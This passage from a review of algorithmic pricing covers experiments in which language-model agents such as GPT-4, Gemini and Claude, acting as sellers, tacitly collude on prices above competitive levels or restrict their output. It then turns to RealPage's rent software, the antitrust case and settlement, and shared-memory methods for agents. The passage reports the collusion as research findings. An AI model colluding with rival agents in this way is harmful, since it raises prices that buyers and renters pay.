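Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 into the two-firm pricing market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning. Each agent received an instruction to maximise long-run profit, a record of recent rounds and the notes it had written for itself. Without communicating, the agents reached prices above the Nash level within 300 rounds, whereas Q-learning programs had needed hundreds of thousands. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the instructions affected how high the prices went.

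Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested which features of such a set-up matter, mostly using Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They used the same market and a harsher one in which all buyers choose the cheaper seller. In the harsher market, each unit costs 0.10, buyers pay at most 0.36, and the two firms sell a total of 1,000 units per round. If both charge 0.36, they split the sales and earn 130 each. A firm that undercuts by one step of 0.013 takes the whole market and earns 247. Undercutting stops being profitable only when both prices are no more than two steps above cost, so the Nash prices are 0.126 and below.

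Two configurations of the same model produced opposite outcomes in this market. In one, the agent set a new price every round after reading a full record of the last 100 rounds, including its rival's prices. Over five runs of 300 rounds, buyers received only 15% of the total gains from trade, which corresponds to an average price of about 0.32.

In the other configuration, the agent never saw its rival's prices. It read a summary of how often it had charged each price and what it had sold and earned on average, similar to the running averages that simple own-experience learners keep. It then assigned a probability to each of 21 allowed prices, and the program drew prices at random from this distribution for the next 25 or 50 rounds. In ten runs of 2,000 rounds for each of these two intervals, prices fell to the Nash region and buyers received 95% of the gains.

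The two configurations differ in several features, so Bichler and colleagues varied one or two of these features at a time in the milder market. The index is 0 at the Nash price of 1.47 and 1 at the collusive price of 1.93.

| Change to the high-price configuration | Price index |
|---|---|
| None | About 1 |
| Agent picks from a list of prices, or gives a probability for each | About 1 |
| Full record, but covering fewer rounds | No lower |
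| Rival's prices hidden | Roughly half |
| History summarised | Roughly half |
| Rival's prices hidden and history summarised | Lower still |
| Both of these, with probabilities that apply for 50 rounds | 0.13 |

The information an agent read therefore mattered much more than the form of its answer. Each row covers only five runs, and runs with less information varied widely, so the effect sizes are uncertain. When agents saw full records and rival prices, 96–99% of their notes discussed the rival, for example how to avoid a price war. When they saw summaries and rival prices were hidden, only 3–6% did, and most notes were about which prices had sold well. A summary by price also obscures the order of events, which probably makes it hard to tell when a rival cut its price because it had been undercut.

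Bichler and colleagues found that a simple formula could reproduce the behaviour of the agents that set prices every 25 rounds. The formula keeps much of the agent's previous mix of prices, gives more weight to recently profitable ones, and gives less weight to prices above the one used most. When the formula replaced the agent, its final average price differed from the agent's by only 0.020 on average. Prices drifted down because of the lower weight on higher prices, and the formula's separate penalty for failing to sell was close to zero. The agents did learn from their own profits, but whether their prices fell to the Nash region also depended on this bias against raising them.

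Hiding a rival's prices doesn't always restore competition. In a single run of 300 rounds in the harsher market, Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that read full records with one that read summaries and chose probabilities every round. When both saw each other's prices, the first mostly kept its price at the ceiling, while the second matched it or charged one step less and took 66% of the profit. When the second agent could no longer see its rival's prices, the average price fell from 0.36 to 0.26, still far above the Nash region, because the second agent could infer from its own sales that high prices were still profitable.

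In another run, the agent with full records faced a program that raised its price one step after a round with a sale and lowered it one step after a round without one. From the third round on, the agent charged the same price as the program. This split the sales between them every round, so the program kept raising its price, and both reached the ceiling in round 21. The people in the 1,200-round experiments also came to collude partly by matching their rivals.

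The same agent did badly against a program that used the rival's price to calculate what every possible price would have earned. This program set its price one or two steps below the agent's and took 71% of the profit over 300 rounds. After about 200 rounds, the agent stopped charging a high price, and both prices fell to about 0.19. Q-learning programs also competed harder when they could calculate what other prices would have earned.

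### Different models with the same information

Different models that received the same prompt behaved differently in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), so the information in the prompt did not determine the outcome by itself. Lee used four cheap models from different companies, set to reason as little as possible before answering. Four sellers competed in a version of the milder market, where the Nash price is 1.33 and the collusive price is 2.05. Each agent saw all four prices from the last 20 rounds but only its own sales and profits. Lee ran 11 combinations of models 20 times each, with 200 rounds per run.

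| Model used by all four sellers | Share of the possible gain from collusion |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | 72% |
| DeepSeek Flash (DeepSeek) | 24% |
| GPT-5 nano (OpenAI) | None |

The GPT agents gained nothing from collusion because their prices drifted above the collusive level, where too many buyers leave the market. Judged by profit alone, they would look competitive. The results for Claude and Gemini are striking because four human sellers usually don't collude. Sellers also had a strong incentive to cheat. A seller that cut its price from 2.05 to 1.50 while the others kept theirs at 2.05 would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 and lower each rival's to 0.08.

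Mixing models made no significant difference on average, but it did affect which agents earned the most. Gemini agents charged the highest prices throughout, but they earned less than the DeepSeek and Claude agents, which charged a few cents less. Once prices had settled, Gemini agents cut their own price in response to only about a fifth of new undercuts.

This pattern suggests that imitate-the-best could lower prices in such a market. The highest earner is a seller that charges slightly less than the leader. If every seller copied it, including the leader, none would keep the price up. Lee's agents could not follow this rule directly because they did not see one another's profits.

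Cahyono (2026) found in *Sticky Collusion* that language-model agents' memory led them to keep colluding with new partners, whereas Q-learning programs lost most of their collusive gains when re-matched.

### Sellers that choose quantities

In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) studied GPT-4 agents that chose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering their own costs. After each round, an agent saw the price, total output, and its own decisions, costs and profit. With only two firms, it could find its rival's output by subtracting its own from the total, but it didn't see the rival's investment or costs, so it couldn't reliably tell which firm had earned more.

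In nine two-firm runs of 300 rounds, the agents produced less than the Nash quantity. Average prices over the last 50 rounds ranged from 110% to more than 180% of the Nash price, and prices sometimes exceeded 200%. In a market of five unequal firms, average prices were 12–32% above the Nash price in three runs. The four largest firms restricted their output. The smallest, with 5% of the market, produced more than its Nash quantity and at times earned more than twice its Nash profit.

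GPT-4 reached the Nash outcome in all three runs against a rival that always produced the Nash quantity, and in all three against a rival that calculated its best response. Prices also came close to the Nash level in the five-firm market when best responders ran the two largest firms, which together had 60% of the market.

Deshpande and Jacobson concluded that the agents restricted output deliberately, because the agents had shown they could find the Nash quantity and almost always made the most profitable investment. They also calculated that two firms that switched to best responses would reach the Nash outcome within about three rounds on average.

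But a simple win-continue, lose-reverse rule would also produce part of this pattern. It would lead to a best response against a rival whose output never changes, and to collusion between two firms that move together. The calculation about best responses doesn't rule out such a rule, since it uses a profit formula that the agents did not have. The investment results are also weak evidence of intent. Investment lowered a firm's own costs whatever its rival did, so an agent could learn the value of investing from its own results much more easily than the value of producing more.

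### Copying successful assistants

No rule required these sellers to copy the most profitable agent. Researchers have mostly studied that kind of rule in social dilemmas. An early example is *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024). Its agents met in random pairs, and one could give the other some of its resources. The recipient received twice what the donor gave up, so everyone could gain if everyone gave. After each generation, the best-performing half survived, and new agents wrote their strategies after reading advice from the survivors.

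Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those based on GPT-4o and did not rise reliably among those based on Gemini 1.5. The design combined several influences: the agents could learn during the game, they knew that only the best half would survive, and new agents wrote their own strategies instead of copying old ones exactly.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied agents that didn't learn during the game. They asked three models to write strategies for agents that put either the group or themselves first. Each model then turned its strategies into computer programs. A program could respond to how many others had cooperated in earlier rounds, but it couldn't rewrite itself. They collected 512 programs for each combination of model, attitude and game.

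They then simulated 512 users with AI assistants. In each generation, every user compared its payoff with that of another user chosen at random and might copy that user's choice of model and attitude. A user who switched received a new program drawn from the set for that model and attitude, rather than a copy of the other user's program. Willis and colleagues reasoned that people could tell each other which model their assistant used and what they had asked it to do, but usually wouldn't know exactly how it worked.

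Users copied each other according to a fairly weak form of the Fermi rule. Payoffs ranged from 0 to 1, and even a user with a payoff of 0 had only a 73% chance of copying one with a payoff of 1. Users also had a 0.25% chance per generation of changing their model at random, and the same chance of changing their attitude. Willis and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 2,000 generations for each game and group size.

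The agents played three games, each lasting 20 rounds. In the public goods game, players' contributions were doubled and shared among the group. In the collective risk game, everyone received a benefit if at least half the group contributed. In the third, players harvested a shared resource that regrew only if enough of them held back. The table shows averages over the last 100 generations. Welfare is scaled so that 0% is the lowest possible total payoff and 100% is the highest.

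| Game | Groups of 4: group-first users | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 64: group-first users | Groups of 64: welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Selfish instructions dominated in large groups, and welfare collapsed in all three games. In the public goods game, group size matters for two reasons. A player who contributes one unit gets half a unit back in a group of four, but only about 0.03 units in a group of 64. Small groups also differ more from one another by chance. If half the users have group-first assistants, about one in 16 groups of four will consist entirely of such users, but this almost never happens in groups of 64. Cooperation can therefore spread through copying, as in the models where players copy members of successful groups.

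The choice of model also mattered. In large groups, selfish users of GPT-5.4 Mini made up 65% of the population in the public goods game and 80% in the collective risk game. When groups of four shared a resource, 84% of users ended up with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, split almost equally between the two attitudes. Gemini's programs managed the resource well in groups of four, but in groups of 64 they achieved only about half the possible welfare, even when all of them had group-first instructions.

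Willis and colleagues did not simulate agents that learn from their own experience, so the collapse in large groups doesn't show that copying is worse than learning that way. Own-experience learners could also stop contributing in the public goods game. The spite effect is also weak in their design, because users mostly compare themselves with people in other groups.

In other designs, a language model decides how to act while a fixed formula determines whom to copy. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, gave eight agents written strategies for ordering meals when a group splits the bill. The agents could punish those who ordered expensive meals, and they switched strategies according to the Fermi rule. In this small, preliminary study, punishment reinforced cooperation, as it does in an older mathematical model with the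 same strategies. Because the researchers wrote the strategies, the study mainly tests whether a language model can carry out such instructions.

### Separating selection from rewriting

When a language model rewrites a successful agent's instructions, it may tend to change them in a consistent direction, for instance by making them longer or more careful. Behaviour would then change over the generations even if success had no influence on which instructions survived. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that they could not rule this out.

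Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, added a condition that measures this drift. They gave 20 agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 a difficult arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, accuracy didn't affect earnings, but agents paid 1 unit for each token (a short piece of text) they wrote.

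When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it. The program picked one of the five most profitable agents at random, and the model rewrote that agent's instructions for the newcomer. The neutral condition had no money. Two random agents were replaced in each round, and each newcomer received a rewritten version of another randomly chosen agent's instructions. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times.

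| Condition | Accuracy: first round | Accuracy: last round | Tokens: first round | Tokens: last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for each token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% when agents copied successful agents, but it also rose to 67% in the neutral condition, where success played no part. This second rise was not statistically significant on its own, though it suggests that rewriting may account for some of the improvement. The difference between 94% and 67% in the last round was significant, so copying did raise accuracy. The increase in tokens could be due to rewriting alone, since the final difference between the conditions (443 and 383 tokens) was not significant.

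Where agents paid for tokens, copying counteracted any drift towards longer answers. An agent that wrote 309 tokens lost 209 units per round and went bankrupt in the fifth round, while one that wrote 160 lost 60 and lasted until the seventeenth. Instructions to answer without showing any work therefore spread, and accuracy fell because the model needed the extra text to calculate correctly. In eight of the ten runs, all the final agents' instructions descended from those of a single original agent.

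The agents did not know how they earned money, received no feedback and had no memory, so they could not have learned from experience or planned to cut corners. Copying and rewriting must therefore have caused the change. The experiment is less informative about strategic interaction, because one agent's answer did not affect what another earned. No agent could get ahead by harming its rivals, as an agent can in a Cournot market.

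### What the model already knew

Prior knowledge is harder to measure than drift in rewriting. Texts about the prisoner's dilemma are common, so a model may recognise the game and reproduce a strategy from its training data. The table compares what could change the agents' behaviour in each design and what information they had about the game.

| Study | Agents learn from results in their prompts? | Successful agents copied? | What the prompt reveals |
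|---|---|---|---|
| Bichler and colleagues; Lee | Yes | No | Costs and possible prices, but not how demand works |
| Deshpande and Jacobson | Yes | No | Past results, but not the market's equations |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Yes | Yes, through advice | The rules, and that the best half survives |
| Willis and colleagues | No | Yes: model and attitude | The rules of the game |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | No | Yes: rewritten instructions | The task, but not how agents earn money |

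Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) provides some evidence of how much recognition matters. He asked four models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the prisoner's dilemma. Some prompts used the language of game theory, while others disguised the game as, for example, a trade negotiation. He then simulated populations of 12 agents in which strategies with higher payoffs were more likely to spread, until all the agents had the same attitude. The table shows how often that attitude was aggressive, out of 500 simulations for each combination.

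| Model | One third aggressive at first: open / disguised | Two thirds aggressive at first: open / disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% / 5% | 12% / 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% / 24% | 24% / 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% / 19% | 36% / 60% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% / 12% | 22% / 46% |

For every model, aggressive strategies took over more often when the prompt disguised the game. Strategies spread by the same rule either way, so the difference must come from the strategies the models wrote. Perhaps models that recognise the prisoner's dilemma draw on the many texts that recommend cooperating in it. But the disguise also changed the setting, and the models had to translate their strategies back into the original game. Either change could also have affected the strategies.

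Models can also differ before they have any results to learn from. In Lee's markets, Gemini opened with higher prices than the other models did. Bichler and colleagues showed that the same model can end up at very different prices depending on what it reads, and Lee showed that different models can end up at different prices after reading the same kind of record. It is therefore risky to attribute an outcome to in-context learning without testing several models, or to a model's character without varying its information.

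How much a model cooperates can also change from one version to the next. Vallinder and Hughes found that Claude agents cooperated most and GPT agents least, but GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models that Zúñiga Bolívar tested. The two studies used different games, so newer models may explain only part of the reversal.

### Changing only the source of learning

No study here keeps the models and a shared market fixed while varying only whether the competing agents learn from their own results or from other agents' results.

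*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) came close with a simulated fishery. Its agents shared a stock of fish that regrew each round and collapsed if overfished. The prompts gave no payoff formula, partly so that the models couldn't simply recall a strategy from training. Agents could punish one another, and the researchers separately switched on information about other agents' results and a vote on a common fishing rule.

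| What the agents had | Average rounds before collapse |
|---|---|
| Only their own history and feedback from the fishery | 16.2 |
| Information about other agents' results | 17.6 |
| A vote on a common rule | 27.1 |
| Both | About 23 |

The last figure follows from the overall average of 21.0, since each condition had the same number of runs. The averages cover three models, rich and poor fisheries, and populations that began with selfish, altruistic or mixed attitudes. Information about others added little on its own, and the agents did better with a vote alone than with a vote and this information. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents may have imitated others who did well in the short term because they caught too many fish. Information about others sometimes helped when the agents started out altruistic.

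The language-model agents read about other agents' results and decided for themselves what to do. Gupta and colleagues call this social learning, although no rule made the agents copy anyone. The simpler simulated agents in the same study did copy others based on payoff. In a rich fishery, these simpler agents did best when selfish and altruistic agents started out together. Mixed groups of language-model agents had no consistent advantage, which the researchers attribute partly to the lack of direct copying.

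Showing a language model its rivals' profits is not enough to make it copy the most successful one. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) compared language-model agents with two conventional search algorithms in a task where agents could see others' choices. The language-model agents copied most often, but how much an agent copied was only weakly correlated with its payoff (0.25, compared with 0.87 to 0.90 for the search algorithms).

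The cleanest comparison is in *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026). Ten agents each chose repeatedly from the same 25 options, whose average rewards they did not know. The agents did not compete, since one agent's choice had no effect on another's reward. In half the simulations, an agent could also look at what another had just chosen and earned. The models, options and limits on how much text an agent could write were the same in both sets of simulations.

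Over 100 rounds, being able to observe others changed total rewards by +1.5% for Qwen3-14B, +4.0% for Ministral-3-14B and −20.7% for GPT-OSS-20B. When token use was equal, none of the three models gained a clear advantage from observing others. A conventional algorithm earned significantly more when it could observe others, so the information itself was useful.

In 93% of comparable cases, the option the GPT-OSS agents copied was better on average than the best one they had found themselves, so copying bad choices was not why they did worse. Once they saw a good option, they tended to settle on it, and the group tried far fewer options. Some agents, especially those running on Qwen, also used so many tokens deciding whether to observe someone that they had none left to make a choice. They completed 81% of their turns when they could observe others and 98% when they could not.

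Jha and colleagues tried reserving tokens for the choice itself and, separately, forcing agents to search alone in 15% of rounds. Neither change allowed the agents that observed others to outperform those that learned alone. Because no agent could reduce another's reward, the spite effect can't explain these results. Copying can make a group do worse even without competition, by leaving too few agents searching for better options.

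## Rental pricing software: competitors' data in one system

The agents in the studies described so far made their own decisions, even when they could see what others had earned. Many American landlords instead get advice on rents from one company, RealPage, whose software has used confidential records from competing landlords. The US government accused RealPage of helping landlords raise rents together, which the company denies. The most detailed economic study of such software found signs of coordination, but also that users lowered rents faster than other landlords in a recession.

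### How the software recommends rents

RealPage licenses three programs: AI Revenue Management (AIRM), YieldStar and Lease Rent Options (LRO). *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (White House, 2024) estimates that landlords used RealPage's programs for nearly one in four rentals in apartment buildings.

According to the US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) on its settlement with RealPage, AIRM and YieldStar used competing landlords' records of rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers, tenants' responses to those offers, and current and expected occupancy. RealPage took these records from the software that landlords used to manage leases and collect rent. LRO relied on data that landlords entered by hand, some of it confidential. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on Pinnacle, a large apartment manager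 in Texas, adds that landlords supplied their data daily.

AIRM has three predictive models. One estimates how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for an apartment at a particular property. The other two estimate how likely a current tenant is to renew, one before the landlord approves a renewal offer and the other afterwards, using the rent offered. The software combines these estimates with other inputs to work out supply and demand at the property, then recommends a rent for each floor plan. If a property had too little history, RealPage could supplement it with another property's data.

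Rules called guardrails could override the models. According to the Department of Justice, the software used competitors' data to set a minimum and a maximum rent. It never recommended less than the minimum, but it could recommend more than the maximum. Another guardrail raised the recommended rent once a floor plan reached its target occupancy.

Landlords did not have to follow every recommendation. Pinnacle reviewed the recommendations daily and used them to set its rents. Landlords could also have the software apply recommended rents automatically. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026) repeats the allegation that RealPage used several strategies to get property managers to accept its recommendations automatically.

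### The allegations and the settlement

The Department of Justice sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property management companies to the case in January 2025. It alleged that RealPage and the landlords had unlawfully agreed to share confidential data and to use software designed to align their rents. It also accused RealPage of monopolising, or trying to monopolise, the market for such software, and alleged that competing landlords had discussed pricing strategies at meetings RealPage organised.

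RealPage agreed to a settlement in November 2025. The terms distinguish between training a model and running it to recommend a rent for a particular property.

| Use of competing landlords' non-public data | Rule | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending a rent | Not allowed | Data from another metropolitan area, if the property and its owner lack two years of suitable data; surveys from before 30 September 2024 |
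| Training a model | Data must be at least 12 months old and not from an active lease | None, but lease data at least 16 months old automatically count as inactive |
| Using rents to train a model | Not allowed | The model that predicts responses to approved renewal offers may use old offers |
| Training a model to detect local differences | New models may not distinguish areas within the country | The three existing models may distinguish states and larger regions |

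RealPage must also let recommended rents fall below the minimum by the same percentage as they can rise above the maximum. Each landlord must choose that percentage. RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting recommendations. A monitor will check RealPage's compliance for three years.

A 12-month delay makes the data much less useful for tracking what rivals charge now. It would do less to stop a model from learning how tenants respond to rents, since old data may still show this. The ban on training with rents largely prevents such learning, except for renewal offers. In *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), the American Antitrust Institute asked how the settlement would prevent RealPage from setting common pricing rules, and why RealPage could still use any competitor data to recommend rents.

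A federal judge approved RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage denies wrongdoing and says it settled to avoid lengthy litigation. In September 2026, Pinnacle agreed to stricter terms that bar it from using outside pricing software trained on other companies' data, no matter how old the data are.

Nine states are still suing RealPage, and around the end of September 2026 a court refused to dismiss their case. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a separate court approved settlements of nearly $360 million with renters. The settlements did not require a court to decide whether RealPage had broken the law. The District of Columbia has its own lawsuit, but a judge cancelled the March 2027 trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords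 Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

### Better forecasts or coordinated rents

In a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), RealPage's lawyer said that its use of pooled data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies, benefiting renters. He pointed out that the data include the rents tenants actually pay, which are typically lower than advertised rents. A program that used only advertised rents might therefore overestimate what competitors charge.

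In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) found evidence for part of this defence. They combined rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019 with records of which management companies used pricing software. Between 2008 and 2010, during and after the financial crisis, users charged lower rents than comparable landlords and filled more of their apartments. During the recovery, from 2014 to 2016, they charged higher rents and had more vacancies.

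The recession helps distinguish better forecasting from coordination. Landlords who quickly notice falling demand should cut rents, while those who coordinate should keep rents higher than they otherwise would. The lower rents are therefore strong evidence that the software helped landlords respond to the market. In a boom, both explanations predict higher rents and more vacancies, so Calder-Wang and Kim needed other tests.

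The first test compared neighbourhoods where different shares of landlords used the same program. Users had higher rents and lower occupancy where more of their neighbours used the same program, while the number of neighbours using the other leading program had no significant effect. If the program only improved forecasts, users' rents and occupancy should rise or fall together as more landlords adopt it. The results therefore suggest coordination among users of each program, although differences in costs could produce the same pattern.

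They then estimated how renters in ten cities choose between apartments. From this, they calculated the markup over cost that landlords would charge if each maximised its own profit, and the markup they would charge if all users of the same program maximised their joint profit. Subtracting each markup from the rent gives the cost implied by that assumption. If an assumption is wrong, its implied costs will tend to vary with conditions that should affect only markups.

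Joint profit maximisation fit the data better for users of YieldStar and for users of LRO, which belonged to another company until RealPage bought it in December 2017. Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant evidence that the two groups coordinated with each other before the purchase. They could not determine from their test whether all the users had begun to coordinate as one group after it.

In 2019, the difference between the two markups averaged $25 per apartment per month, and landlords used the software for about 4.2 million apartments. Calder-Wang and Kim put the total at about $1.5 billion a year, although multiplying these figures gives $1.26 billion. The estimate covers only the cost of coordination and does not subtract what renters may have gained from lower rents in recessions. It also comes from comparing two simplified models, and Calder-Wang and Kim stress that they did not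 observe landlords coordinating.

In an article published by PYMNTS, Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol give a reason the effect might be small. When most apartments are full, a tenant who leaves one building has few others to move to. A landlord who raises the rent alone therefore loses fewer tenants to rivals, so landlords gain less from raising rents together.

Sharing information can also change prices without collusion, because landlords who know more about demand may set different rents even if each considers only its own profit. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method to separate this effect from collusion.

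### Why pooled data can raise rents

In the basic Cournot market, firms that copy their most profitable rival reach the competitive outcome. But landlords who share far more information with a common adviser may end up charging more than competitive rents, because the adviser can compare what happens when landlords change their rents separately with what happens when they change them together.

The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) takes two figures from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's study. If a typical building raises its rent by 1%, it loses about 4.79% of its tenants. If all buildings raise rents by 1%, each loses only about 1.93%, because tenants can't avoid the increase by moving to another building.

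Suppose a market has just two buildings. Each lets 100 apartments at $2,000 a month, makes $420 on each and has a few vacancies. If one raises its rent by 1%, or $20, it loses 4.79 tenants on average and the other gains 2.86.

| Change in rent | First building's monthly profit | Second building's monthly profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | $42,000 | $42,000 |
| First cuts by 1% | $41,916 | $40,799 |
| Both cut by 1% | $40,772 | $40,772 |
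| First raises by 1% | $41,892 | $43,201 |
| Both raise by 1% | $43,151 | $43,151 |

If the first building cuts its rent, it earns $84 less than before but $1,117 more than its rival. A rival that copies the more profitable building will cut its rent too, which leaves both worse off. If each building instead compares only its own results, and the two change their rents at different times, both will stay close to $2,000.

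An adviser with both buildings' records can compare months when both raised their rents with months when neither did, instead of ranking the buildings by profit. It can then find that each building earned $1,151 more when both raised their rents. If it aims to maximise their joint profit, it will recommend that both do so.

The result depends on whose profit the adviser maximises as well as on the data it has. An adviser could also use pooled data to separate the effect of a building's own rent from the effect of its rival's, and then recommend the rent that is best for each building alone. In this example, rents would then stay near $2,000.

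Like firms using win-continue, lose-reverse, a program that ignores the rival's rent can arrive at high rents by mistake if both buildings usually change rents at the same time. Data on rivals could correct this error.

It is unclear which of these mechanisms, if any, operated in RealPage's software. The Department of Justice's documents establish that RealPage pooled landlords' data. Calder-Wang and Kim found statistical evidence that users' markups were closer to the joint optimum, but they did not have access to the programs and say they can't explain how the coordination arose. The idea that the software learned what happens when many landlords change rents together is an inference.

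The guardrails could have raised rents without any such learning, because a minimum based on competitors' data limits how far a landlord who follows the recommendations can undercut those competitors, whatever the models predict.

The results for LRO also raise doubts about how much the pooled data mattered. Its users' markups were also consistent with joint profit maximisation, although RealPage says LRO had no access to the database behind YieldStar and AIRM. Using the same program may have been enough to align rents, but the confidential data that some landlords entered by hand could also have contributed.

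### What a common supplier wants

A supplier can't assume that its clients will follow advice that benefits them as a group. Once both buildings in the example charge $2,020, either can earn $50 more a month if it alone goes back to $2,000. As in the Cournot market, the temptation would probably be greater with more competitors.

The economist Joseph Harrington (2022) modelled a supplier that designs a pricing program to maximise its own profit and sells it to competing firms, each of which decides whether to adopt it. In his model, the program makes the firms' prices respond more strongly to changes in demand, which raises their profits and leaves buyers worse off, but having a common supplier does not reduce competition between the firms.

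RealPage's users behaved partly as this model predicts, with lower rents in the recession and higher rents in the recovery. But the model doesn't explain why their markups would be closer to the joint optimum. That would require an additional factor, such as guardrails that limit undercutting or an agreement among the landlords to follow the recommendations.

The court in the renters' case applied a test that weighs a practice's harm to competition against its benefits, rather than treating the alleged scheme as ordinary price-fixing, which is automatically illegal. According to *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026), it did so because algorithmic pricing was new and because the landlords had joined at different times, had not communicated directly, had not handed all their pricing decisions to the software and had no way to enforce the scheme.

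### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software may also raise prices when competitors do not pool their data. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied the spread of pricing software among German petrol stations. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) reports that in local markets with two stations, margins rose by 28% when both adopted the software. Prices did not change at stations without local competitors. According to Frick, margins did not change significantly when only one of the competing stations adopted the software.

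Margins rose only where programs competed with each other, which suggests that the programs' responses to each other caused the increase. If better demand prediction alone had raised margins, they should also have risen at stations with no competitors and at stations whose competitor had not adopted the software. This would not have required pooled data, because petrol stations display their prices and each program could respond to its rival's. However, the pattern does not rule out that competing stations bought their software from the same company.

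The increase took a couple of years, which fits the idea that the programs gradually learned to charge more. But the stations changed their prices about once an hour, and at that pace the Q-learning programs in simulations would take decades to settle on high prices. If learning caused the increase, the stations' software must have learned much faster. People may also have contributed. Frick notes that an earlier study of human collusion, by Byrne and de Roos (2019), found a similar timescale.

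## AI agents that learn from shared logs and from each other's outputs

RealPage's software drew on far more leases than any one landlord had signed. Designers of AI agents have a similar reason to pool records, because an agent that can use other agents' experience can avoid repeating their mistakes. Designers can train one model on another's outputs, let several agents share experience or a single neural network during training, or give agents a shared log of past tasks to consult while they work. Most research on these methods uses tasks in which one agent's success does not hurt the others. In a market, a shared log could lead to any of the three benchmark outcomes, depending on how the agents use it.

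### Learning from other agents during training

Developers can train one model on another's outputs by collecting a "teacher" model's answers and adjusting a "student" model until it tends to give similar ones. This is imitation, but not necessarily imitate-the-best, because the training data doesn't have to include how well the answers worked. If developers trained four pricing models only on one another's prices, the models would probably become more alike, as people do when they match their rivals' average, but the training would not favour any particular price. If the developers kept only the most profitable seller's outputs, the training would be imitate-the-best.

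Developers can also combine the two kinds of learning by deriving an agent's behaviour from demonstrations and then refining it with ordinary reinforcement learning, as Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020) note in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

One method lets agents share experience while all of them are still learning. Each agent has one neural network that chooses actions and another that estimates how much reward to expect. If an action earns more reward than expected, the agent becomes more likely to repeat it. Here, an agent also becomes more likely to take an action that earned another agent more than expected. It gives the other agent's experience more weight if it was more likely than that agent to take the action.

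Christianos and colleagues compared this method with independent learning, where each agent uses only its own experience, and with training a single network that all the agents use. Sharing experience helped a great deal when rewards were rare. In the hardest of several tasks with simulated warehouse robots, the final number of deliveries was about 70% higher with shared experience than with independent learning, and about 160% higher than with the single network. In the easiest version of a food-collecting game, the three methods did about equally well.

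The method assumes that one agent's experience is useful to the others. This is largely true of robots in the same warehouse, but may not be true of sellers with different costs. Even agents that can use each other's experience may do better if they share only some of it. *Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that sharing all experience improved performance less, and less consistently, than sharing a selection.

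### What agents put in a shared memory

Language-model agents can learn from a shared log without further training, because a program can add log entries to their prompts. Four systems published in 2026 work this way.

*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents ShareMem, which separates procedures from personal preferences. In the paper's example, employees each have their own copy of an assistant. One assistant's coding procedure may help the others, but its user's preferred way of naming things may not. The shared entry therefore describes the procedure and which preferences to check, and each assistant looks up those preferences for its own user.

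*MemCo* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates general knowledge from local detail. Each agent remembers where the kettle is in its own simulated kitchen but shares only the procedure of filling a kettle before heating it.

XferAgent (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) turns every completed task into a note labelled as a success or a failure. A failure note describes the strategy that failed or a check the agent should have made. The shared version leaves out the original task and the answer.

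In *MemCollab* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), different models attempt the same problem, and a language model then compares a preferred attempt, usually a correct one, with the others. The resulting entry is a rule about what to do and what to avoid. In one probability problem, for example, an attempt failed because it treated dependent events as independent.

### How entries get in and out

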